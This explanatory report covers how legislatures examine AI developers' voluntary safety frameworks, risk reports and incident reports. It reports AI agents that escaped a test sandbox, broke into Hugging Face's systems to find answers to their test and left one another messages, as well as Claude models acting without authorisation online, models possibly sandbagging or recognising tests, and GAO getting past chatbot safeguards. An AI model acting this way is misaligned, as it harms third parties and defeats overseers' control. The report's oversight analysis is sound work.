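# How legislatures scrutinise the safety reports and frameworks that AI developers publish voluntarily

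## What do AI developers publish about safety, and why do legislatures examine it?

A handful of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models power chatbots and "agents", which are programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The companies publish a good deal about the dangers of their own products, mostly by choice, including which tests they ran, what the models could do and what went wrong. Legislatures, which are elected law-making bodies such as the British Parliament, the US Congress or a state assembly, don't help write these documents, but their members have begun to read them and question the companies about them. The documents contain much of what outsiders can learn about a new model's risks, and it is up to lawmakers to decide whether it is good enough for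 companies to report on their own conduct in this way.

### Four kinds of document

A safety framework is a standing policy in which a developer names the dangerous capabilities it tests for, the thresholds at which extra safeguards become necessary, and what it will do when a model crosses one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first company to publish such a policy, in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an independent research organisation. The ninth version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026. One of its thresholds concerns AI that automates AI research. Anthropic will treat that threshold as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress runs at double the expected rate and automation is a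 plausible cause. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, propose changes to it. The board of directors approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees with a say in how the company is run.

Developers publish a system card, which some call a model card, with a particular model to report the tests on it. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes the strongest cyber capabilities of any model it has released. It also raises its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing something other than what its makers intend) from very low to low, citing recent incidents in cybersecurity testing. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves the relevant release decisions, but the detailed sign-off procedure in the company's scaling policy applies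 to risk reports, not cards.

A risk report covers a developer's models as a whole. Anthropic has promised one every three to six months. Its specialists draft the report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer give final approval before the board and the trust see it. The board and the trust must approve the report only where the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the same risks anyway. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that the August 2026 edition ran to 186 pages and disclosed an unreleased model more capable than any Anthropic had sold until then. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) presents its argument as numbered claims, for instance that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and then lists ways the argument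 could fail. One section is Claude's own review of the assessment.

Developers write incident reports after a model or agent has done something harmful or unauthorised, so these reports have no timetable. OpenAI's best-known example is a technical report, published in August 2026, on a break-in by its agents at another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote the report itself and engaged the security firm CrowdStrike to check key findings. METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that study dangerous AI behaviour, assessed what the models had done and were to publish separately. When OpenAI (2026) first announced the incident, it placed the review under the oversight of its own Safety and Security Committee.

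### Where the promises came from

The promise to publish dates from July 2023, when several companies agreed eight commitments with the Biden administration. The sixth, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), was to publish a report for every significant new model, covering its safety evaluations, its limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and companies could withhold findings about dangerous capabilities if disclosing them would be irresponsible. The White House presented the commitments as a first step towards binding rules, and the companies intended to keep to them until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

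Ten months later, at a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea, sixteen organisations from several continents, including Google, Meta, Mistral AI, Samsung and Zhipu.ai, agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France. The text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains the most demanding promise in any of these agreements. Each signatory is to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risk below them. The signatories set the thresholds themselves, with input from "trusted actors" such as their home governments. Compliance was uneven from the start. METR's index of the published policies, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, records that IBM had only summarised its existing practices and that Samsung's framework dealt with AI running on devices.

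The most recent agreement is the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI), which Trump and six executives signed on 29 September 2026. The six were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, whose developer xAI is now part of SpaceX, and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Each company is to run internal controls on its models, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee receive the reports. The accord contains no penalties (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026), and it does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. Trump called it "morally binding" and spoke of naming about ten people to oversee it (Rugaber,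 Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

None of the accord's four measures commits a company to publish anything, and the auditors' findings go to the company's own directors. Companies do promise publication in the 2023 and 2024 texts, and the Seoul text says they should also share more sensitive detail with trusted actors, including the government of the country where they have their headquarters. That passage does not mention legislatures, so a committee of British MPs has no promise to cite if it wants more from an American developer than the public version.

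### What "voluntary" means

No law obliges a developer to make a voluntary commitment or to keep it, so the company can change the commitment without outside approval. In October 2024, for example, version 2.0 of Anthropic's framework lengthened the promised interval between evaluations from three months to six. Anthropic argued that rushing made the tests worse, and disclosed that its latest evaluations had come three days late. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of such changes.

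The February 2026 rewrite made much deeper changes. Earlier versions had committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on and had made later trust between companies and governments harder to build. GovAI thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments the company would not follow in practice, but worried that other firms would use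 the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

GovAI's point about honesty seems right, since a promise the company would have abandoned under pressure never offered much protection. But a lawmaker who saw that promise as a reason not to legislate was relying on something a single board could withdraw. The Seoul text allows signatories to change their approach if they publicly explain why, as Anthropic did. It is much less clear that a policy under which the company "would strongly consider pausing" still meets the Seoul commitment not to deploy at all in the extreme case.

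Developers that break a promise without first rewriting it have also faced few formal consequences. At Anthropic, staff can report a suspected breach. If the company finds that the report is sound and involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board and may tell the public. Outsiders can criticise a developer publicly. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to everyone on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a model card until 16 April, and explained the gap by calling the release "experimental". *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by the campaign group PauseAI, accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises, which no jurisdiction enforced. The complaint about late publication is the weaker part of PauseAI's case, because the relevant paragraph is about assessing risks before release and Google said that it had tested the model internally. PauseAI also had a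 stronger complaint, about Google's promise to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments took part in its risk assessments. When reporters asked whether the British government's testers had been involved, Google gave no direct answer.

Those testers work for the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines models which developers choose to share with it. In September 2026 Anthropic chose not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, a first for a major model according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a digest by a London law firm. The decision drew criticism but broke no law. Voluntary standards can still stop a release, though. The same month OpenAI cancelled the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI judged that it did not meet the company's own safety standards. Some of this is changing, since California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE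 Act have written the idea of a safety framework into law.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Most of the scrutiny in autumn 2026 stems from one incident. In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards deliberately switched off, in a "sandbox", a computing environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Agents running on an unreleased research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol exploited an unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with program packages, and reached the open internet from 8 July. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to their test. Using passwords and keys they found exposed online, they broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July, ran code on 41 production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI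 detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, informed Hugging Face the next day and went public on 21 July. Agents had been leaving one another messages in the package store since May, and on 27 June, after a security alert, on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

Other disclosures followed quickly. On 30 July Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had entered real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* acknowledges another case, reported by AISI on 4 August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during AISI's own testing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Anthropic later added a fourth case of its own and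 that Meta also disclosed a testing incident. By the end of September Google had confirmed a containment failure too. On 23 September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had got into the country's Medicare statistics portal in June. The timing of disclosures matters to legislators as much as the hacking, because under a voluntary system the developer decides when to tell the public. In the Australian case, the news came from the prime minister three months after the event.

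### Legislature, government and regulator

Several public bodies with different powers reacted to these events. A government, or executive, runs the state and sets policy. Trump's accord was an act of government, as was the order California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed on 18 September, giving a group of experts two months to recommend stronger state AI safety laws. A regulator applies existing law to an industry or a type of conduct. The US Federal Trade Commission, for example, polices competition, and its chairman said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that wanted exemptions from competition law. Prosecutors and attorneys general enforce the law in individual cases. On 30 September California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued a subpoena, a formal demand for evidence, to OpenAI over its models' cyber incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas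 OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

Most legislatures keep watch over the government as well as making law. They do this largely through committees, small groups of members who specialise in a subject. A committee cannot fine a developer or order it to withdraw a model, but it can review, question and respond. It reviews by reading what a company has published and comparing it with earlier versions and with what other witnesses report. It questions companies by letter or in hearings where executives answer in person. It responds by publishing its findings, recommending action to the government or starting on a new law. In September 2026, for example, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses of the British Parliament, described the law on AI as "patchy and confused" and asked for new legislation, an independent oversight body and a statutory basis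 for AISI. These recommendations do not bind the government or AI companies.

In early December 2026, members of the US Congress were still circulating bills and proposals to make incident reporting mandatory, require continuous independent evaluation of the most advanced models and set federal safety standards, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). They had not agreed which of these ideas to put in a final law, whether federal rules should override state rules, or whether the Senate needed a new committee to handle the subject.

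## What can a lawmaker learn from a published safety report?

Safety reports are long and technical, but each contains an argument that a reader without technical training can follow. The developer sets a limit, claims that its models are within it and offers evidence. A committee member can examine that argument in six steps:

1. Find the threshold in the developer's safety framework.
2. Find the claim that the models are below the threshold, or that the safeguards are adequate.
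3. Find the evidence for the claim.
4. Find out who produced the evidence, and what any outside reviewers could see.
5. List what the developer has redacted or left out.
6. Compare the framework with its previous version to see whether the developer has weakened a promise.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is useful practice for lawmakers because later documents show how well its claims held up. It covers the company's models as of 15 July, a week after version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect.

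### The threshold and the claim

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage important work, and one concerns AI that automates research. The research threshold is the easiest to follow because Anthropic defines part of it numerically, as a doubling in the pace of AI progress.

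If the pace of progress doubles, one year brings as much progress as two normal years would. Anthropic's example uses "effective scale", a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. If a normal year multiplies effective scale by nine, a year at double the pace would multiply it by about 81 (9 × 9). The wording covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed.

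A lawmaker can also check what the developer promises to do once it crosses the threshold. Here Anthropic plans stronger security and closer monitoring of its own AI development, but it doesn't promise an automatic halt. It commits to delay only in certain situations that depend on its rivals, for example when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

In the August report Anthropic concluded that it had not yet met the research threshold, according to SiliconANGLE. But it was "less confident in this assessment than we were in prior risk reports". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company's reason, which was that its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. A committee should give that admission as much attention as the claim, because it means Anthropic was relying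 more on judgement than before.

### The evidence and the people who checked it

The remaining measurements gave mixed evidence of how much more capable the unreleased Model 2 was than Mythos 5, the strongest model then on sale. The blogger thezvi highlighted two of them in *Anthropic Risk Report*. On a test of how far a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. On a combined index of benchmark scores, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which thezvi equated to about a month of progress.

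A low score on a test of a dangerous skill is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, and they could deliberately underperform ("sandbag"). Anthropic acknowledges this weakness, and Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports its view that models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe.

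Anthropic concedes that several of its numbered claims about misalignment would fail if the first one did. The first claim concerns covert capabilities, roughly a model's ability to do harm without leaving signs in its actions or written reasoning. A reader short of time can start with the list of limitations on page 67 and Claude's review on page 72.

The argument also assumes that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour, and its record gives some reason to doubt this. thezvi noted that Claude had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, and that Anthropic found the resulting break-ins only after events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. US congressman Greg Casar made the same criticism in a published letter to Anthropic, saying that the earliest incident dated from April 2026 and went undetected for about three months.

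Anthropic's own staff wrote the report, so outside reviews matter a good deal. METR, the research group that also examined the Hugging Face incident, reviewed two parts of the report on very different terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted its text, though it redacted nothing.

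METR saw a private version of the report and much other internal data when reviewing the section on automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold by then. METR had been more critical of the previous edition, from February. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk.

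METR also published a longer study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's researchers spent 11 weeks on it and estimated that benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The plausible range was 1.5 to 2.8, which includes the doubling in Anthropic's threshold. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

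Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic changed its answer five days later, on 10 November, when it amended the prospectus for its planned share sale to state that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic had judged that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both can be true, because the card concerns one model and the prospectus concerns the direction of the company's research. But a committee that read only the system card would have missed the more important news, which Anthropic had put in a document for investors.

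It is also unclear what the November decision requires Anthropic to do. In the policy, Anthropic promises a full external review of a risk report if the report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the research threshold. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and may publish anything except confidential details. But Anthropic could argue that no particular model has crossed the threshold, so the promise doesn't yet apply.

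### Redactions and omissions

Since July, Anthropic has had to disclose each redaction in the public version of a risk report, and it aims to give a brief reason. Permitted reasons include legal duties, trade secrets, public safety and privacy. A committee can therefore count the redactions and sort them by reason. It might accept those made for public safety and ask to see the trade secrets in private.

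Redactions also limit what readers can learn from outside reviews. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote of METR's longer study that "we redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible. But according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR disclosed that the redacted material included some of the findings that had most informed its conclusions about risk, so the public has to take that part of the analysis on trust.

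Omissions are harder to spot than redactions because nothing marks them. The simplest check is to compare the contents page with recent news. The blog rud.is (2026) noted that offensive hacking had no chapter, risk rating or threshold in the August report, although hacking incidents changed Anthropic's assessment more than anything else did.

A lawmaker can also read Claude's review of the report. Anthropic gave the model, Mythos 5, access to internal documents and asked it to judge the report's honesty. *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, says the model found the report mostly candid but listed three problems: one section was more reassuring than the full record allowed, a mechanism for excluding data had failed repeatedly, and Anthropic had left out the most informative incident. Anthropic called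 the criticism fair and published it. A company's own model is hardly an independent reviewer, but its criticisms are specific enough for a committee to pursue.

Sometimes a developer omits a problem from its report because it doesn't know about it. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons were off on the platforms where contractors chat with its models to produce feedback. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported 133 million exchanges involving about 50,000 people. An internal setting had switched off both the filters and the logging, so nothing alerted Anthropic's monitors. The company later used another model to search the conversations and found 1,197 suspicious ones but no clear malicious use, iXBT reported. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, published while the filters were still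 off, did not treat these platforms as a source of risk.

Anthropic itself disclosed the failure in August and conceded that the failure made other unknown problems more likely. This disclosure counts in favour of publishing such reports. The blogger thezvi, who had been sceptical of them, wrote that the August edition contained alarming information that Anthropic did not have to disclose.

### Comparing versions of a framework

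Anthropic makes it fairly easy to compare versions of its policy. It publishes a log of changes, keeps old versions online and releases marked-up copies of most updates. The company writes the log entries itself, so a reader should check the important ones against the policy text. The last column of the table below is a judgement of how each version affected the promises.

| Version | Main changes | Effect |
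|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Promised a pause if safeguards were not ready for more capable models | Starting point |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Replaced fixed tests with a reasoned case that models are well below a threshold; doubled the interval between evaluations to six months | Looser |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes; dropped a promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
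| 2.2, May 2025 | Excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard covers | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Ended the promise to keep risk acceptable whatever rivals do; added risk reports and a public list of safety goals | Looser on action, stricter on disclosure |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Specified that the research threshold means doubling the pace of AI progress, rather than researchers' productivity | Clearer |
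| 3.2, April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request external reviews and approve the reviewers | Stricter |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Looser |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrowed the research threshold; required disclosure of redactions; cut the number of staff entitled to a fully unredacted report | Mixed |

Version 3.3 shows why exact wording matters. Its threshold for new weapons now concerns models that could replace the scarce human experts needed to develop them, which thezvi considered a reasonable main scenario but too narrow to be the only one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, applies the new wording. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of the threshold. The system card alone doesn't show whether the model would have crossed the old threshold.

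The July change raises a similar question. Version 3.4 clarifies that the research threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if AI has made that progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should detect runaway acceleration, which a steady trend is not. This is a sensible reading of the threshold's purpose, but the company adopted the new wording a week before the August report's cut-off date, and only Anthropic can say whether the old wording would have changed the result.

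A developer may also loosen a rule that it has just failed to keep. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some tests in one area had not been designed to show the safety margin its first policy required, equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale. Version 2.0 of the policy replaced the requirement with more general language. Anthropic argued that nobody could yet estimate such margins with confidence. That may well be true, but outsiders could no longer use the sixfold figure to check the company's work.

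System cards can change after publication, so a committee should record the date of the copy it used. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic corrected the summary of its Mythos 5 card, which had described the alignment risk as "low" while the detailed section rated it "very low". A committee can also check whether a company has met its own goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), for instance, records that on 6 October the company completed a goal for testing its safeguards, nearly three months early, and preserves the goal's original wording.

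### Five questions for the developer

A committee member could take these questions to Anthropic without any technical knowledge:

1. In August you reported that you had not met your threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In November you told investors that you had. What have you stopped, started or delayed as a result?
2. Does that decision oblige you to have your next risk report reviewed by outsiders, and could you prevent them from publishing their findings?
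3. Would your July models have crossed the threshold under the wording you used before 8 July?
4. Your own model's review criticised you for leaving out the most informative incident. What happened in that incident, and why did you leave it out?
5. Your biological weapons filters were off for eleven months before you noticed. Which other safeguards have you checked since then, and what did you find?

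The answer to each question is a fact or a decision, so members can tell whether the company has given one. They would learn much less by asking whether Anthropic takes safety seriously, because any executive will say yes.

### How developers compare

A lawmaker can't tell from one developer's report whether that developer's openness is normal for the industry. The broadest comparison is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), by academics at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. It scored thirteen companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their flagship models. IBM scored highest, with 95, and xAI and the image generator company Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. The average was 40, a marked decline on the year before, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025).

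The companies' scores may not be strictly comparable, because the researchers didn't gather information about every company in the same way. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) records that seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, submitted their own transparency reports, while the researchers prepared reports for the other six, among them Anthropic and xAI. A company that takes part can point researchers to information they might otherwise miss. The models assessed, which include OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Grok 3, are also old by now, so a committee shouldn't treat the 2025 scores as a verdict on what the companies publish today.

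A company could score well on the index without having a serious plan for dangerous capabilities, because the index also covers subjects such as training data and environmental impact. Very low scores are more informative. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that xAI and Midjourney shared nothing about the risks of their models or the steps they took to reduce them. It concludes that disclosure depended mainly on how much each company chose to prioritise it, because the industry as a whole had little incentive to be open.

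A transparency score doesn't show whether a company has kept its Seoul commitments. A committee can roughly check this by looking in each framework for the thresholds and the promise to stop that the Seoul text calls for. Members should also ask whether a developer has more than one framework. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complained that the company had written, alongside its main policy, a weaker compliance framework with nothing binding on models it uses only internally.

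### What no published report can contain

Even a complete and honest report goes out of date. Anthropic's August report covered events up to 15 July, and METR found that the company had finished training two more unreleased models, Model 3 and Model 4, by October. Outsiders learned of them in November. A model can be the strongest in the world for only a few months, so a report published every three to six months will usually describe the previous generation.

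A developer also can't report reliably on its rivals. This matters because some of Anthropic's promises to delay development depend on what its competitors are doing, which it has to judge from outside. A committee that questions several developers could collect information that none of them has alone.

A company also can't decide for the public whether a model's benefits justify its risks. Anthropic commits to giving its own answer in every risk report, but however careful that answer is, the company is judging a risk to other people from a product it profits from.

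A company's culture is perhaps the hardest thing to learn from its documents. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, including the system card for its GPT-6 Astra model, resigned in autumn 2026 and argued that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, quotes his view that lawmakers and companies need to look beyond specific rules to culture. A report can list every test a company ran without recording whether a worried employee felt able to delay a launch. To find that out, a committee has to question current and former staff.

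## Who checks the claims on a legislature's behalf?

A committee member who reads a safety report closely can spot a vague threshold or a missing incident, but can't rerun the tests behind the report. That takes engineers and computing power, and any test that needs more access than a paying customer has also requires the developer's permission. Members therefore rely on specialists in the legislature, the government and independent research groups. Their findings depend largely on how much access the developer gives them.

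### The Government Accountability Office

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) carries out investigations for Congress. It usually examines federal agencies, whose records it has a legal right to see. It has no general right to a private company's records, so it often has to rely on what developers tell it. In a 2024 assessment of generative AI, for example, GAO reported that some developers said specialist teams checked models for harmful content and could delay a launch. It could add only an expert's warning that a developer might not use such teams on all its models.

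In spring 2026 GAO tested AI products itself, without telling the developers. Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat from New Hampshire, had asked how people could misuse commercial AI tools to threaten national security or the economy. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), the investigators chose ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok based on survey and web traffic data, then randomly assigned two of them to a scenario about a mass-casualty bombing and two to one about an attack on the electrical grid.

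GAO published the results in *Artificial Intelligence*, a report dated 16 October 2026 and released to the public on 18 November. Every platform's safeguards took effect at some point, for instance by refusing a request or removing information. The investigators got past them with common techniques, and in less than 12 hours each platform had produced information that could help someone carry out an attack. GAO checked that information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged the plans largely viable. International Business Times UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) mentions flaws in the plans, such as inaccurate maps, overlooked physical barriers and a proposed date on which no event was scheduled. GAO withheld its prompts and did not reveal which chatbot had given which answers.

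The developers replied in letters that GAO printed with the report. Anthropic made the most serious objection, that GAO had no baseline group of investigators using only ordinary sources such as search engines, so nobody could tell how much the chatbots had added. GAO agreed that such a comparison would be useful but replied that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope. That answer is awkward because GAO wrote in its summary that the platforms did in hours what would otherwise take weeks or months. Members should treat that claim as the investigators' opinion, since the test did not measure the difference.

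GAO also agreed with Anthropic that its own tests had too few trials for statistical significance and that nobody should use the results to compare platforms. A single success still shows that people can get past a safeguard, though not how often they would. A developer that has claimed its protections are adequate now has to explain a specific failure.

OpenAI complained that GAO had not clearly separated what ChatGPT contributed from what the investigators already knew or found elsewhere. The complaint is fair, because the investigators did draw on outside sources and their own experience in assembling the plans. OpenAI also ran the requests behind 325 responses through its newer GPT-6 Astra model, which generally refused more often. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that OpenAI conceded that three of the original responses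 fell short of its policies. SpaceXAI argued that the paid American accounts used in the test carried a lower risk than free or foreign ones, and Google pointed out that its models had changed since the test.

All four companies said they had improved their products since the test, but members cannot independently check whether the improvements would have stopped the investigators. GAO published its findings more than five months after the end of spring, so they went out of date much as a developer's own report does. A repeat test on current models would help, especially if it included the baseline that Anthropic wanted. Anthropic also asked for enough detail to reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards.

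GAO normally ends a report with recommendations to the agency it has examined, but it made none this time because the platforms belong to private companies. Kevin Walsh, who co-wrote the report, described what to do next as "almost a society or a civilization question". Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress, has promised that one of its first hearings will be about AI safety.

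### Research offices

Legislatures' own support bodies mostly help members by explaining things to them. The Congressional Research Service, part of the Library of Congress, writes briefings for members of Congress and answers their questions in confidence. It sets out options but does not recommend one. The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology does similar work on a smaller scale for both Houses of Parliament, and is best known for short briefings that outside experts review before publication.

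Neither office runs a laboratory or has the right to inspect a company. Their staff can help a member understand a safety framework and find experts who disagree with it, which may be what the member needs before a hearing, but they can't establish whether a developer's filter works.

Congress once had a larger body for technical questions, the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 to study the likely effects of new technologies. A board of senators and representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw the office. With the help of outside panels, it wrote about 750 studies on subjects from lie detectors to missile defence. A new Republican majority ended its funding in 1995 as part of a drive to cut Congress's own spending. Critics had also complained that its studies, which often took more than a year, arrived too late to influence decisions.

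Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could revive the office simply by funding it. Slowness would be a bigger problem now than it was in 1995, because an 18-month study of AI models would describe systems that their makers had already replaced. A revived office could still do useful work on questions that change more slowly, such as how to design an audit, but it would need its own testers as well as authors to check developers' claims about new models.

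### The AI Security Institute

AISI already has such testers, and developers let them examine some models before release. By December 2025 it had spent two years testing models in areas including hacking, chemistry and biology. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* records that every system's safeguards could still be bypassed. But the time AISI's testers needed to find a general method of doing so had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. GAO's success a few months later is consistent with these findings.

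AISI has little formal power, however, as officials confirmed to the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 13 October 2026. The Argentine news site Infobae reported that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that the institute does not certify models or give a yes or no to any of them. It also cannot stop a company from releasing a model that AISI considers dangerous. When MPs asked Cat Little, the top official at the Cabinet Office, the department responsible for AISI, whether the whole system was voluntary, she said that it was for the moment.

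When a developer reports in a system card that AISI tested a model, members should take this to mean that government scientists had a chance to look for problems, not that they approved the release. The developer may have released the model despite what they found.

AISI can still persuade developers. OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee that they would act on a warning from AISI or the intelligence services, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*. OpenAI's representative said that it could halt a model's training or release, and Anthropic's said that it would withdraw a model if the evidence was convincing. Both added that they don't always control a model once another company hosts it. These commitments were also voluntary, and the developer would decide what counted as convincing.

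MPs have worried about access for some time. In May 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee responded to press reports that AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, had been unable to examine some unreleased models. Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* describes what the committee wanted from ministers:

- which models the institute had tested before release, how, and with what results
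- whether developers had changed anything as a result, or had declined to
- which models it had been unable to get, and why
- the names of any developers that had refused access, with their reasons

The list is still good because it covers facts that only the government and the developers have. It also gives companies something to lose by refusing, even though the committee has no power to punish them. Computer Weekly asked the department responsible at the time whether the institute had tested all the promised models, and received no answer.

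The question became urgent again in September 2026, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1. De Zoete wrote to Liam Byrne, the chair of the business committee, that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to the model, and that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Later that month the White House reportedly asked both companies to withhold newer models until American authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), citing Politico, quotes a senior US official calling this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

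The 2024 committee assumed that a developer would be responsible for any refusal. If the White House did make this request, naming the company would blame the wrong party, and British MPs can't question an American official about the decision. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not list them all. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that he also warned that a country relying on other people's technology had to be realistic about how permanent any arrangement was.

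AISI also works for ministers, who largely control what MPs hear from it. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, read out passages he had selected from a letter AISI had sent him over the preceding weekend. He was speaking to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of other committees. In the letter AISI warned, while stressing its uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*.

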